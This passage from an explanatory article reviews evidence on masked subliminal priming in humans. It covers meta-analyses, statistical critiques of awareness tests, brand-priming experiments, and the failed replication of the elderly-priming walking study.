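| Primes that were symbols, such as digits | 0.91 |
| Primes that were words | 0.51 |

These comparisons overlap, because a study of digits usually also has a small category. When Van den Bussche and colleagues considered several features together, category size and whether the primes were new still affected priming. Both explanations are therefore partly right. Practised responses account for much of the priming in a typical number task, but priming still occurs when they can contribute little. Priming also increased with the primes' visibility. The estimated priming effect at a d′ of zero was 0.44, although what it means depends on how well the studies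 measured visibility.

New primes can sometimes work even when people don't fully understand the word. In the 1996 response-window experiments, none of the primes had appeared as targets for the same person, but given the result with "smile", they may have shared fragments with words that had been targets. A large category reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The lexical decision results are more direct evidence that people process the meaning of masked words, because related and unrelated primes call for the same response.

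The lexical decision results are also the ones that publication bias probably inflated. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish positive results, so an average of published studies can be too high. Van den Bussche and colleagues checked for this by comparing published with unpublished results and by testing whether small studies reported larger effects, as they would if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

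For categorization, they found no relation between a study's size and its effect size, and no reliable difference between published and unpublished results. For word recognition and reading aloud, smaller studies reported larger effects. The average was 0.50 in published conditions and only 0.22 in unpublished ones, which was not reliably different from zero. The eight unpublished conditions were too few to establish the size of the gap. The signs of bias disappeared when the researchers kept only unpublished conditions and those published after 1998. They did not calculate an average corrected for bias, so 0.47 is best read as an overestimate of unknown size.

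A later meta-analysis, *Non-cognate translation priming in masked priming lexical decision experiments*, combines 64 experiments from 24 studies of a narrower kind of masked priming, in which bilingual people see a word in one language and then its translation. The word pairs were non-cognates, meaning the translations did not resemble each other, so shared fragments like those in "smile" are unlikely to explain the priming. The average effect size was 0.86 when the prime was in the person's first language and 0.31 when it was in the second. This supports the view that masked primes can activate more than letter patterns or practised responses, although a bilingual person may also have direct links between a word and its translation.

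### How long, in which task and by how much

The 1996 experiments suggest that the influence of a masked word is mostly gone after about 100 ms. But in the categorization tasks in Van den Bussche and colleagues' meta-analysis, longer intervals between prime and target went with slightly more priming, after adjusting for the novelty of the primes and the size of the category. Practised responses may explain the difference, because a response triggered by the prime can build up for a while before the target arrives, whereas the activation of meaning seems to fade. The average interval in these tasks was only 106 ms, so the result is little evidence of what happens after several seconds. In Vicary's supposed cinema experiment, the flashes were five seconds apart, and most of the audience would have needed far longer than that to reach the snack counter.

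Masked priming also depends on attention. Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002) found that number priming vanished when people were not attending at the moment the prime and target appeared, even if the two were the same number. A prime thus seems to work only when a person is ready for a stimulus at that moment. People watching a film have no reason to be ready, unlike laboratory participants, who prepare for a stimulus hundreds of times in a row.

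The Paris Brain Institute's *unconscious under conscious influence* describes experiments in which participants saw a context word followed by a masked word with more than one meaning. Only the meaning that fitted the context produced priming. This is further evidence that people can process the meaning of a masked word, but it also suggests that a masked word has limited power to introduce an idea unrelated to what the person is already thinking about.

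The effects range from 12 ms, which Meyen and colleagues found in the number task, to 56 ms in Marcel's experiment and 74 ms in Greenwald's 1989 experiment. The larger figures come from early experiments that other researchers, and sometimes the original ones, had trouble repeating. An effect of 12 ms is less than 3 percent of the time people took to respond. Unless a response window forces them to hurry, people mostly press the button they would have pressed anyway, slightly sooner or later. Claims that a hidden brand name can change which drink someone chooses therefore go well beyond these experiments and need separate evidence.

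## The dispute over whether masked primes are unseen

Masked priming is evidence of influence without awareness only if people fail to see the primes. If they see them faintly, or on some trials, the effect may be a weak form of ordinary visible priming.

The standard argument for unconscious processing is that if people identify a prime no better than chance (the direct measure) but it still changes their responses (the indirect measure), they must have processed it without awareness. *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious Processing* calls this the classical dissociation paradigm. The paradigm's main assumption is that d′ on the direct measure shows how aware people were of the prime.

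In 2014, a group led by Leanne ten Brinke used this argument to claim that people detect liars better unconsciously than consciously. Participants watched videos of suspects and judged which ones were lying. They were right 49.6 percent of the time, no better than guessing. They then sorted words such as "deceitful" and "honest" into two categories, with a masked picture of a suspect before each word. They responded faster when the picture and the word matched, as with a liar before "deceitful".

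Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Studying unconscious processing* that people who score at chance may still have seen something. The question may be too hard. For example, someone who glimpsed the eyes of a masked face may not be able to tell whether the face was male or female. People may also lose interest during a long series of trials in which they hardly ever see anything. In the number task, the visible target can interfere too. If the prime was a 2 and the target a 6, someone who saw the prime may confuse them and answer "larger".

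Two reviews raised doubts like these, one by Charles Eriksen and a later one by Daniel Holender in 1986. Holender argued that a report of not seeing a stimulus should be backed by chance performance on an objective test, and that unconscious processing was limited to automatic, well-practised responses. According to *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, the field fell into disregard for a decade or more after each review. Its later revival depended on better direct tests, though many of these were still weak.

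### Direct tests with too few trials

Researchers usually collect much less data on whether people can see the primes (the direct test) than on whether the primes affect them (the indirect test). In a set of 12 studies that Stockart and colleagues cite, participants did an average of 82 trials of the direct test and 335 of the indirect test.

The 1998 number experiment by Dehaene's group collected far less data on whether people could see the primes than on the number task itself. Twelve people did 512 trials each of the number task, but only six took one direct test of visibility and seven took the other, with about 100 trials each. The researchers had chosen a prime duration of 43 ms because it was the longest at which the direct tests gave no significant result. Meyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 people, who did 256 trials of each task. Sensitivity to the primes was clearly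 above chance, with a d′ of 0.26, or about 55 percent correct. When they kept only the first seven people and the first 112 trials from each, to match the original test, the d′ was slightly higher, at 0.31, but no longer significantly different from zero. The original participants may therefore have seen the primes just as well, but the test was too small to show it.

Pooling many small tests can reveal awareness that each of them misses. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, describes a meta-analysis of 67 experiments on contextual cueing, in which people learn to find an object faster in arrangements they have seen before. None of the experiments had found significant awareness of the repeated arrangements. Together, they showed a small but reliable awareness effect of 0.16 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.22). The average test had a power of about 0.2, meaning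 it had about a one in five chance of detecting awareness when it was present. Contextual cueing is a form of learning, not masked priming, but *The Conscious Side of ‘Subliminal’ Linguistic Priming* raises the same concern about experiments with masked words, which also tend to have few participants and short visibility tests.

### Keeping only the people who seem unaware

In many experiments, participants as a group score above chance on the direct test. Researchers often then exclude everyone who scored above chance and look for priming in the rest. The remaining participants apparently did not see the primes, so any priming among them looks unconscious.

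This method is flawed because a score on a short test depends partly on luck. Suppose someone sees enough of the primes to be right 55 percent of the time in the long run. On a test of 82 trials, this person has about a one in five chance of scoring 50 percent or less. Some people who can see the primes a little will therefore end up in the "unaware" group. Their bad luck on the direct test doesn't affect their priming, which can still come from what they saw. If the "unaware" group took the direct test again, their average score would probably rise towards the average for all the participants, an effect called regression to the mean.

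Shanks demonstrated the effect with 200 simulated participants. Their average priming effect was 101 ms, their average d′ on the awareness test was about 0.3, and the correlation between the two measures was 0.28. He then kept only those with a d′ of zero or below. Their average priming effect was still 64 ms (95 percent confidence interval 43 to 85 ms). The size of the drop follows from a simple formula:

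expected z(priming) = r × z(awareness).

Here z is a score's distance from the average in standard deviations, and r is the correlation. People who are 1.3 standard deviations below average on the awareness test should be only 0.28 × 1.3 = 0.36 standard deviations below average in priming. The weaker the correlation, the more priming remains among people selected for low awareness scores.

This means researchers would find priming in the selected group whether or not any of it was unconscious, so finding it in a real experiment doesn't show whether the selected participants were aware of the primes. The same problem arises when researchers keep all the participants but discard the trials on which participants reported seeing something. Shanks concludes that such selection cannot support claims about unconscious processing unless researchers correct for the bias. *Progressing, not regressing*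 proposes one correction. Stockart and colleagues mention several others but consider them too new to recommend any.

### Measurement error

Some researchers keep all participants in the analysis and check whether people who see the primes better also show more priming. If the correlation is close to zero, they argue, awareness can't be causing the priming. But random error in either measure weakens the correlation, and small samples make the estimate imprecise. In one contextual cueing experiment that Shanks discusses, the correlation was 0.14, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.62, which is compatible with both no relationship and a strong one. Miguel Vadillo and colleagues warned in 2022 against drawing strong conclusions from the lack of a correlation when the measures are unreliable.

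Measurement error also distorts estimates of priming at zero visibility that come from a fitted line, as Greenwald's did in 1996. Suppose that priming comes entirely from what people see. It is zero when d′ is zero and rises by 40 ms for each unit of d′. If the average d′ is 0.3, the average priming effect is 12 ms. Now suppose that half of the variation in the measured d′ is random error. Error of this kind flattens the fitted line to half its true slope, or 20 ms per unit. The line still passes through the two averages, so its height at a d′ of zero is

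12 − 20 × 0.3 = 6 ms.

In this example, measurement error makes half of the average priming appear unconscious, although none of it is. Stockart and colleagues describe the reliability of many awareness measures as modest at best, so error this large is realistic. The same kind of error could have produced Van den Bussche and colleagues' estimate that priming persists at a d′ of zero.

### Putting both measures on one scale

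Meyen and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would apply even if every direct test were long and reliable. To claim that a prime affected people more than they could report, researchers have to compare the direct and indirect measures, but the standard argument doesn't include this comparison. Researchers use the direct test to measure how often people are right about a single prime, and the indirect test to check whether two averages differ. With enough trials, two averages can differ clearly even if a single trial contains almost no information.

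Meyen and colleagues illustrate this with the weights of newborn babies. Boys are slightly heavier than girls on average, but the overlap is so large that someone guessing a baby's sex from its weight will be right only about 55 percent of the time, a d′ of 0.25. If the same person weighs 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys, the difference between the averages will be almost ten times its standard error, the typical size of a chance error. Weight is the only information available in either task, yet by the standard argument the person knows more about the babies' sex when reading out weights than when guessing.

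The same calculation works for priming. Suppose that people respond 12 ms faster on congruent trials, and that their response times within each kind of trial have a standard deviation of 100 ms. The sensitivity of a single response time to the prime is then

d′ = 12 / 100 = 0.12,

which corresponds to an accuracy of Φ(0.06), or 52.4 percent. Someone who used each response time to guess whether the trial was congruent would be right only slightly more often than someone tossing a coin.

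Suppose that 20 people all have this sensitivity on both measures and do the average numbers of trials that Stockart and colleagues report. On the direct test, each person would get about 43 of 82 answers right on average, compared with 41 by guessing. Even for the whole group, the result would be statistically significant only about half the time. On the indirect test, with 335 trials each, the 12 ms difference would be almost five times its standard error and therefore highly significant. A researcher could easily conclude that people were blind to the primes but strongly affected by them, even though their sensitivity was the same on both measures. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an accuracy of 52.4 percent, the group would need about 170 direct trials each, twice the average. Differences in sensitivity between people would make both results less certain.

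To compare the two measures, Meyen and colleagues turn response times into guesses. They find each person's median response time, label every faster trial "congruent" and every slower one "incongruent", and count how often the labels are right. When they repeated the number experiment, the response times gave a d′ of 0.25, almost identical to the 0.26 from the direct test. The priming effect was 12 ms, as in the example above, but the response times varied less, so each one contained more information about the prime. The original study had found a larger effect of 24 ms, but its response times were also more variable. Meyen and colleagues estimate its indirect d′ at 0.29, not reliably different from the 0.2 on one of its direct tests.

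They also reanalysed 15 influential studies that had claimed the indirect measure was more sensitive than the direct one. Of the 44 comparisons in these studies, 8 supported the claim, 35 showed no significant difference, and one showed greater sensitivity on the direct measure. No study's claim held up in every condition. In the lie-detection experiment, which two members of the group had reanalysed earlier, response times identified liars with 50.6 percent accuracy, not significantly better than the 49.6 percent for people's open judgements.

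When the analysis required a choice, Meyen and colleagues chose the option that made an advantage for the indirect measure easier to find. The lack of consistent support for an advantage is therefore stronger evidence against it, but it doesn't show that the two measures were equally sensitive. Many of the original studies were too small to settle the question. The 1998 number experiment, for example, had only a 46 percent chance of detecting a difference between a d′ of 0 and one of 0.25. Converting response times into two categories also discards information, which could hide a real advantage. According to Stockart and colleagues, several later studies that compared the measures directly also failed to find an advantage for the indirect measure.

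The reanalysis challenges the claim that people can extract more from a masked stimulus than they can report, but it doesn't dispute the priming effects. If Meyen and colleagues are right, people asked to identify a prime could report about as much as they had extracted from it. But an accuracy of 55 percent is very low, and someone who isn't looking for a prime may never notice it. A common scale also lets researchers compare priming with other weak influences on perception, including adversarial images.

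Yaron (2025) describes the field as moving back towards a narrower view of unconscious processing. Some of the more ambitious findings have failed to replicate, and others disappeared when researchers controlled for awareness on some of the trials.

### Why the tests may miss unconscious perception

Direct tests can also make researchers underestimate unconscious processing. Keeping people's performance at exactly chance is hard, so an experimenter may shorten or mask the prime until hardly any signal remains. If the priming then disappears, the stimulus may have become too weak to affect anyone, consciously or not.

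Researchers also disagree about what a score above chance means. Some think that people can answer correctly using information they are not conscious of. On this view, the 55 percent accuracy in the direct test by Meyen and colleagues could partly come from unconscious information. Finding the same sensitivity on both measures would then be weak evidence about awareness.

These researchers prefer to ask people whether they saw anything, but the answers depend on how cautious people are. Two people may have the same vague impression of a flicker, but one will say "seen" and the other "not seen". This is called the criterion problem. Sceptics argue that people who are unsure tend to say "not seen", so some supposedly unconscious perception is faint conscious perception that people didn't report.

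Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau designed an experiment in 2015 to avoid this bias. Participants judged the tilt of a striped pattern in two successive displays, then bet on the judgement they felt more confident about. Unknown to them, one of the displays sometimes contained no pattern. If they perceived the tilt unconsciously, they should have judged it correctly more often than chance but bet at random, since a display with an unseen pattern would look the same as an empty one. But whenever people could judge the tilt, they also tended to bet on the display that had a pattern, so the experiment gave no sign of unconscious perception.

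Michel, in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*, accepts these results but disputes what they mean. A person might see a greyish blob in one display and nothing in the other, and sensibly bet on the one with the blob. The bet shows that the person was conscious of something, but not necessarily of the tilt. Unconscious information about the tilt could still guide their judgement of it. Michel uses the term "criterion content fallacy" for mistaking awareness of some part of a stimulus for awareness of the feature needed for the task. He thinks this mistake is common enough that researchers could routinely underestimate unconscious perception, if it exists.

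The distinction is reasonable, because masks can affect some features of a stimulus more than others. For example, a mask hides a shape's outline best at one delay and its brightness best at another. But Michel's argument shows only that the betting experiment is compatible with unconscious perception of the tilt, so evidence that such perception occurs has to come from elsewhere.

### Priming that grows as visibility falls

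Some of the better evidence comes from experiments that don't require the prime to be invisible. With certain masks, a longer delay between prime and mask makes the prime harder to see but increases its effect on responses. Researchers call this pattern a double dissociation. If priming depended only on how well people saw the prime, it should have weakened. The pattern therefore suggests that something other than conscious perception contributes to priming, even if people see the prime on some trials. Researchers don't need to prove that anyone scored exactly at chance, or discard the people who didn't.

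Critics have shown that models with a single underlying process can sometimes produce double dissociations too. The method also needs a lot of data, since random noise can make two measures appear to move in opposite directions. So far, researchers have used it mainly to study low-level processing of simple stimuli, so it provides little evidence about whether people can unconsciously understand a word.

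In a 2003 experiment by Dirk Vorberg and colleagues, the prime was an arrow and the mask was a second arrow, which also served as the target. People were slower to identify the direction of the second arrow if the first had pointed the other way, even though they could not identify the direction of the first. *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* built on this experiment and tried to fix several weaknesses of earlier work. Six people took part over multiple sessions, with extensive training in the direct task to make sure they understood it. The researchers compared the direct and indirect measures separately for each person. In three of the six, the indirect measure was more sensitive when the delay between prime and mask was short.

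This is stronger evidence than a chance score from an untrained group, but it holds only if the direct task was at least as sensitive as the indirect one. If reporting the prime with a button press loses more information than responding quickly to the target, the indirect measure could have an advantage without any unconscious processing. Six people are also too few to show how common the effect is. Meyen and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with coloured stimuli that found a clear advantage for the indirect measure in a proper comparison. The best support for unconscious priming therefore comes from experiments on simple features such as colour and direction, while the evidence for unconscious processing of meaning is more vulnerable to the criticisms above.

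Meyen and Franz, in *Better evidence for unconscious priming*, suggest looking for both double dissociations and an advantage for the indirect measure. An experiment showing both would answer more of the objections than one showing either alone.

### What researchers now recommend

Stockart and colleagues tried to agree on how to run these experiments. Their paper grew out of three meetings of 32 researchers with different views, including Shanks and Meyen. The group adopted ten recommendations, each supported by at least two thirds of its members, and listed nine issues on which they could not agree.

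They recommend measuring awareness with both a forced-choice question about the prime and a report of what the person experienced. The question should be about the feature that is supposed to cause the priming. In the number task, for instance, people should judge whether the prime was larger or smaller than 5, not name the digit. For the report, 78 percent of the group preferred the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which has four levels: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image and a clear image. Most of them also thought that researchers should not count a "brief glimpse" as unaware. A minority disagreed, because a person can glimpse a flash without seeing the feature that matters.

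Where possible, participants should answer both questions on every trial, since visibility can vary between trials. Some trials should contain no prime, to show how often people report seeing something that isn't there. However, answering two questions about the prime after responding to the target can distract participants and weaken the priming.

Both the awareness measures and the priming measure need enough trials, and researchers should justify the numbers they choose. They should also explain why their results can't be due to people or trials they misclassified as unaware. A nonsignificant direct test is not enough to show that people saw nothing. Stockart and colleagues advise using statistical methods that can provide evidence for the absence of an effect, such as an equivalence test, which checks whether sensitivity is below the smallest level the researchers have decided would matter.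 They also encourage researchers to register their analysis plans in advance and share their data.

The group did not agree on whether researchers must show that the indirect measure is more sensitive than the direct one, as Meyen and colleagues argue. It also disagreed on whether to look for double dissociations instead of chance performance. Michel and Peters took part in the meetings and much of the writing, but withdrew as authors.

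*Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* argues that researchers should aim to convince committed sceptics rather than agree among themselves that their methods are good practice, which requires strict measurement and designs that avoid known statistical errors. *If consensus on studying unconscious processing is the answer* welcomes the effort to reach a consensus but calls for a better definition of what counts as conscious. Without one, researchers can agree that someone identified 55 percent of the primes and reported seeing none of them, yet still disagree about whether that person was aware of them. Stockart and colleagues ask researchers to state which definition they use and how their conclusions would change under another.

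## From primes to behaviour: brands, walking speed and replication

The masked primes in laboratory experiments mostly make a button press slightly faster or slower. Other researchers have claimed larger effects, such as changing which drink a person chooses or how fast they walk down a corridor. The experiments behind these two claims use different kinds of prime, though people often treat the claims as one. The brand experiments use subliminal primes, whereas people in the walking experiment read the priming words in plain view and are supposedly unaware only that the words affect what they do next. A failure to replicate one result is therefore little evidence about the other.

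### A hidden drink brand

Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, tested whether a hidden brand name could influence people who already wanted a drink. Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues (2009), in *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain*, describe the procedure. While participants did a visual detection task, the name "Lipton Ice" appeared 25 times for 23 ms each. A control group got "Npeic Tol", a meaningless string of nearly the same letters. Everyone then chose hypothetically between Lipton Ice and a common mineral water, and rated their thirst. Thirstier people were more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only in the group exposed to its name.

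Thirsty people may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with thirst, so in a second experiment Karremans and colleagues gave half of the participants a salty sweet to make them thirsty. Again, the hidden name made people more likely to choose Lipton Ice only if they were thirsty. On this account, the prime can influence which of two ways people choose to satisfy a desire, but it doesn't create the desire. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) had similarly found that thirsty people poured and drank more of a beverage after subliminal images of smiling faces and less after frowning ones, although they reported no change in their feelings.

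Bermeitinger and colleagues thought the visibility test was the weak point of the Lipton experiments. Karremans and colleagues had asked a separate group to report the hidden word, which is harder than picking it from two options. The 23 ms exposure was also fairly long, since some people in Greenwald's 1996 experiments could identify primes shown for 17 ms. Some of the thirsty participants may therefore have glimpsed the brand name.

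Bermeitinger and colleagues had 64 students play a computer game in which a small figure jumped for banknotes. One of two invented logos flashed near the figure for 10 ms at a time, followed by a mask. The logos were for dextrose tablets, which people take to help them concentrate. During breaks, the students could eat tablets from two bowls, each marked with one of the logos. The more tired they said they were, the more they favoured the tablets with the logo that had been flashed. Tiredness accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in this preference.

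This was a better test in several ways. The researchers counted tablets eaten instead of asking about intentions, and each logo served as the hidden one for half of the students. Afterwards, every student did 50 trials of choosing which logo had just flashed, and the average score was no better than chance. However, the researchers measured tiredness without manipulating it. They acknowledge that tired people might be more open to hidden stimuli of any kind, in which case the result would have nothing to do with a need for concentration.

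### Delay, warnings and a failed replication

Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, moved the experiment closer to real shopping. In their first study, a hidden brand name increased thirsty people's intention to buy a drink that competed with the market leader. In the second, it affected thirsty people's choices in a simulated store. The third repeated the second with 15 minutes between the prime and the choice, and the effect disappeared. An advertiser would usually need the effect to last at least that long.

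A warning can also remove the effect. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues showed some of 173 students the name of a soft drink for 17 ms. They told half the students beforehand that a subliminal message was coming and that such messages can affect behaviour. The hidden name influenced thirsty students only if they hadn't been warned. The warned students couldn't have just avoided that brand, because they hadn't consciously seen its name, so the warning must have worked in some other way, perhaps by making them think about what they usually drink.

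*Who does Red Bull give wings to?* reports an online test in which people primed with "Red Bull" rated their desire for the drink at 3.41 on average, compared with 2.57 for people primed with a scrambled version of the name. The difference was small, with a correlation of 0.19 between the prime and the rating. The researchers could not control how long the name stayed on each participant's screen. They removed the few people who reported seeing it, but people who are unsure whether they saw something often say no.

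More recently, Huestegge reported a failure to replicate the effect in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, presented at a 2024 conference. The first experiment had 230 participants, some thirsty and some not, and parts of the results hinted at an effect. The second had 146 participants, all made as thirsty as possible, and the hidden brand name did not affect their choices.

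The second experiment is a useful check because it tested a hint from the first on new people. But if half of the 146 participants saw the brand name, the effect had to be a little over 20 percentage points in the share choosing the drink for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Detecting a change from 50 to 60 percent with the same reliability would take about 385 people in each group. Brand priming in thirsty people remains possible but unproven, because the positive results come mostly from small experiments and the failures, including the BBC's, were too small to rule out a modest effect.

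### Can a hidden stimulus have lasting effects?

Most evidence suggests that subliminal priming fades quickly, but *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos* reports that a briefly shown logo, such as McDonald's, still affected responses to the brand's name more than five seconds later. The effect on related words, such as "hamburger", was mostly limited to shorter intervals. The logos in this experiment were close to the threshold of consciousness, and the researchers call them "minimally conscious", so people may have seen them.

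*Subliminally and Supraliminally Acquired Long-Term Memories Jointly Bias Delayed Decisions* discusses a growing number of reports of longer-lasting effects, most of which depend on repetition or learning. After repeated exposure to the same hidden stimulus, people found it easier to identify when they later saw it clearly. In conditioning experiments, researchers repeatedly paired a hidden picture with an electric shock until the picture alone produced physical signs of arousal. If these results are right, hidden stimuli can leave a trace in memory, unlike the brief activation that masked priming experiments usually measure.

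The boldest laboratory claim comes from Ruch, Züst and Henke's *Subliminal messages exert long-term effects on decision-making* (2016). They showed people subliminal pairs of faces and occupations. When participants saw the faces again almost half an hour later and judged how much each person earned, the hidden occupations influenced their answers. In a second experiment, people saw subliminal pairs of foreign words and their translations, then judged whether visible translations were correct. The influence was not significantly weaker after 25 minutes than after 15.

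These experiments are the best evidence for lasting effects because the hidden information was new to participants. A familiar word could at most activate something they already knew, but they had to connect a face with an occupation to be influenced by the pair. The sceptics' objection to short direct tests applies here too. Neither experiment tested whether a hidden message can make someone want or do something. The face judgements were also guesses about strangers, made with little other information.

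Scientific American describes a still more surprising result from 2007. Researchers flashed hidden words related to intelligence, such as "talent", before a practice exam, and students who received them did better on a midterm one to four days later. This is hard to reconcile with how quickly most masked primes fade, or with the failure of the self-help tapes. It needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

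### Old-age words and walking speed

In 1996 John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that reading a few words could change how people behaved several minutes later. In their best-known experiment, a scrambled-sentence task, participants made sentences out of jumbled words. One group's words included some associated with old age, such as "wrinkles", "gray" and "Florida". The other group got neutral words such as "thirsty", "clean" and "private", according to *Why Cognitive Sciences Do Not Prove That Free Will Is an Epiphenomenon*. Someone in the corridor secretly timed participants with a stopwatch as they left, and those who had read the old-age words walked more slowly.

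Psychologists call this behavioural or social priming. Bargh's explanation is that the words activate the stereotype of old people, which includes slowness, and thinking of slowness makes people more likely to move slowly. *Behavioral Priming 2.0* traces the last step to William James's idea that thinking of an action sets off the processes needed to perform it. In newer theories, people play a more active part by interpreting the thoughts that a prime has made accessible. Either way, the prime has to influence an activity only indirectly related to it, whereas a masked number in the number task prepares the same response that participants are already making.

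The reported effects were very large. For two separate groups, the effect size d is

d = (mean of primed group − mean of control group) / standard deviation within the groups.

Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a critical account of this research on a blog about replication, gives an effect size (d) of 1.04 for the first version of the experiment and 0.79 for an almost identical second version. These values are not comparable with the 0.80 that Van den Bussche and colleagues found for masked primes, because Van den Bussche and colleagues divided by the variation in a difference measured within each person. Here, a d of 1 means that the average primed person walked more slowly than about 84 percent of the control group.

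Each experiment had only 30 participants, 15 per group, so a difference was statistically significant only if d was at least 0.75. If the true effect had been 0.2, any significant result in the right direction would have been at least 3.75 times too large. A large published effect from such a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that the true effect is large.

### The replication in Brussels

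Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment with 120 students in Brussels to address two main concerns about the original. A person with a stopwatch can make errors that favour the expected result, so they hid two infrared sensors in the corridor, 9.75 metres apart, which timed participants automatically on the way in and on the way out. An experimenter who knows which words a participant has read may also behave differently towards them, so the word task was sealed in an envelope that the participant opened, and the experimenters recruited didn't know about the original study.

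The old-age words had no detectable effect on walking speed. Participants who had read them took 6.27 seconds to walk the distance, and the others took 6.39 seconds. The published averages and standard deviations give a d of about −0.07, where a positive value would mean that the primed group walked more slowly, as predicted. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly −0.43 to 0.29, excludes effects as large as the original ones but not a small effect.

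Doyen and colleagues then ran a second experiment to see whether experimenters' expectations could produce the effect. They recruited ten experimenters, who each tested five participants. In a briefing of about an hour, they persuaded half the experimenters that primed participants would walk more slowly, and the other half that primed participants would walk faster. The first person each experimenter tested was an accomplice who behaved as that experimenter had been led to expect. This time the experimenters knew which participants had read the old-age words. The researchers also told them that the infrared equipment was unreliable, so that they would time people with a stopwatch as well.

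| Experimenter's expectation for primed participants | Timing method | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | Infrared sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster | Infrared sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

With the stopwatch, each group of experimenters found what it expected. The sensors also recorded the slower walking but not the faster walking, which came from stopwatch errors. The experimenters' expectations therefore affected both the measurements and the participants. On average, people tested by experimenters who expected slowness took 0.71 seconds longer than people tested by the others, a larger difference than the 0.43 seconds between primed and unprimed participants in the first group. Expectations conveyed by an experimenter's manner may influence people without their noticing, but this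 isn't the influence Bargh had proposed.

Doyen and colleagues concluded that the words mattered too, because expectations alone should also have made primed participants walk faster in the second group. This argument is weak, since each half of the experiment had only 25 participants and five experimenters, and slowing people down may be easier than speeding them up.

The study also complicates the claim that people were unaware of the primes. In the original research, only one of the 19 people questioned noticed an influence. In the first Brussels experiment, only four of the 60 primed participants linked the sentences to old people when asked an open-ended question. But when they had to choose one of four pictures of social groups, primed participants picked the old person more often than chance would predict. About 95 percent saw no link between the words and their walking speed. That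 is evidence of an unconscious influence only if the primes changed how fast people walked, and in the first experiment they apparently didn't.

### Bargh's reply and Kahneman's letter

Bargh responded in a blog post in March 2012. He wrote that the original experimenter had not known which words participants had read. If correct, this weakens the suggestion that the experimenter's expectations caused the effect. He also argued that Doyen and colleagues had used too many old-age words, which could have made participants notice the theme and cancelled the effect. Belgian students, he added, might not associate old age with slowness. Replication Index points out that Doyen and colleagues had chosen their words partly from a survey of 80 people, while the 1996 study did not test whether its participants made that association.

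Bargh also pointed to the many successful studies of behavioural priming, but some of the experiments on old-age words had not reproduced his basic result. In two experiments from 1998, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues found differences of 0.25 and 0.29 between people primed with old age and people given neutral primes, and neither was statistically significant. The researchers focused instead on their finding that people walked faster if they had also judged a specific old person, the Dutch Queen Mother. Other groups reported that priming occurred only in certain people or conditions. Readers could take each of these studies as support for priming, even when the simple comparison with a control group had shown no significant effect.

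Replication Index pooled 15 tests of old-age priming available by 2012. After a correction for publication bias, the average effect was 0.42, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. If the true effect was 0.42, an experiment with 30 people would have had only about a 20 percent chance of a significant result, and two such experiments would have had about a 4 percent chance of both being significant. Doyen and colleagues' failure to replicate the effect was therefore less surprising than Bargh's two successes. The pooled estimate is uncertain because the studies were few and small, and several researchers have mentioned failed replications they never published.

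Later in 2012 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had featured priming in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, wrote to warn Bargh and other leading researchers that their field had become the "poster child for doubts about the integrity of psychological research". He believed in priming, and proposed that they settle the doubts by running rigorous replications themselves. Replication Index calculates that a joint experiment with 400 participants would have had about a 98 percent chance of detecting an effect size of 0.40. The collaboration never happened. Asked in 2013 why he didn't repeat his own experiments, Bargh answered, "I don't think anyone would believe me."

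### Two meta-analyses that found an effect

Priming researchers could cite large reviews in their favour. In *From Primed Concepts to Action*, Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016) combined 352 effects from 133 studies in which people saw words connected to an action or goal and researchers then measured their behaviour. The average effect was 0.33 or 0.35, depending on the statistical model. In a summary, *On Priming Action*, they describe the average as only minimally affected by publication bias. They also found stronger effects for goals that people valued, which fits the results with thirsty participants.

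One of their corrections was trim-and-fill, which checks for a shortage of small studies with weak results, adds imaginary studies to fill the gap and recalculates the average. Critics considered the method out of date. In *Priming Behavior*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis with newer methods and a larger dataset of 862 effects from 351 studies. The primes included pictures as well as words, and concepts such as money and religion that don't name an action. The average effect was 0.37 and changed little when they adjusted for bias.

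One of their methods, a selection model, estimates how much less often nonsignificant results are published than significant ones, then gives the published nonsignificant results more weight. The method works best if researchers run a planned analysis and journals then choose among the results. It can't fully correct for researchers who try several analyses and report only one that gives a significant result, because a false positive produced this way looks like any other significant result. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) argues that a literature built from small studies and selective reporting will exaggerate effects and hide failures.

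Preregistered studies are a check on the corrections, because the researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data. According to Replication Index, the preregistered studies in Dai and colleagues' collection had an average effect of only 0.02. Similarly, a 2019 meta-analysis of money priming, which Dai and colleagues summarise, found an average of 0.31 across 246 effects, but the effect was significant only in the published and unpublished studies that were not preregistered. Ordinary unpublished studies are thus a poor check, perhaps because researchers analysed them as flexibly as the published ones.

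### What happened when other teams repeated the experiments

Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, looked only at attempts to repeat an earlier experiment as exactly as possible. They found 70 such replications, covering 49 findings. The effect was smaller than the original in 94 percent of them. Only 12 produced a significant effect in the original direction, and all 12 were run by teams that included an author of the original study.

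| Studies | Number of effects or replications | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Word primes, Weingarten and colleagues | 352 | 0.33–0.35 |
| Word and picture primes, Dai and colleagues | 862 | 0.37 |
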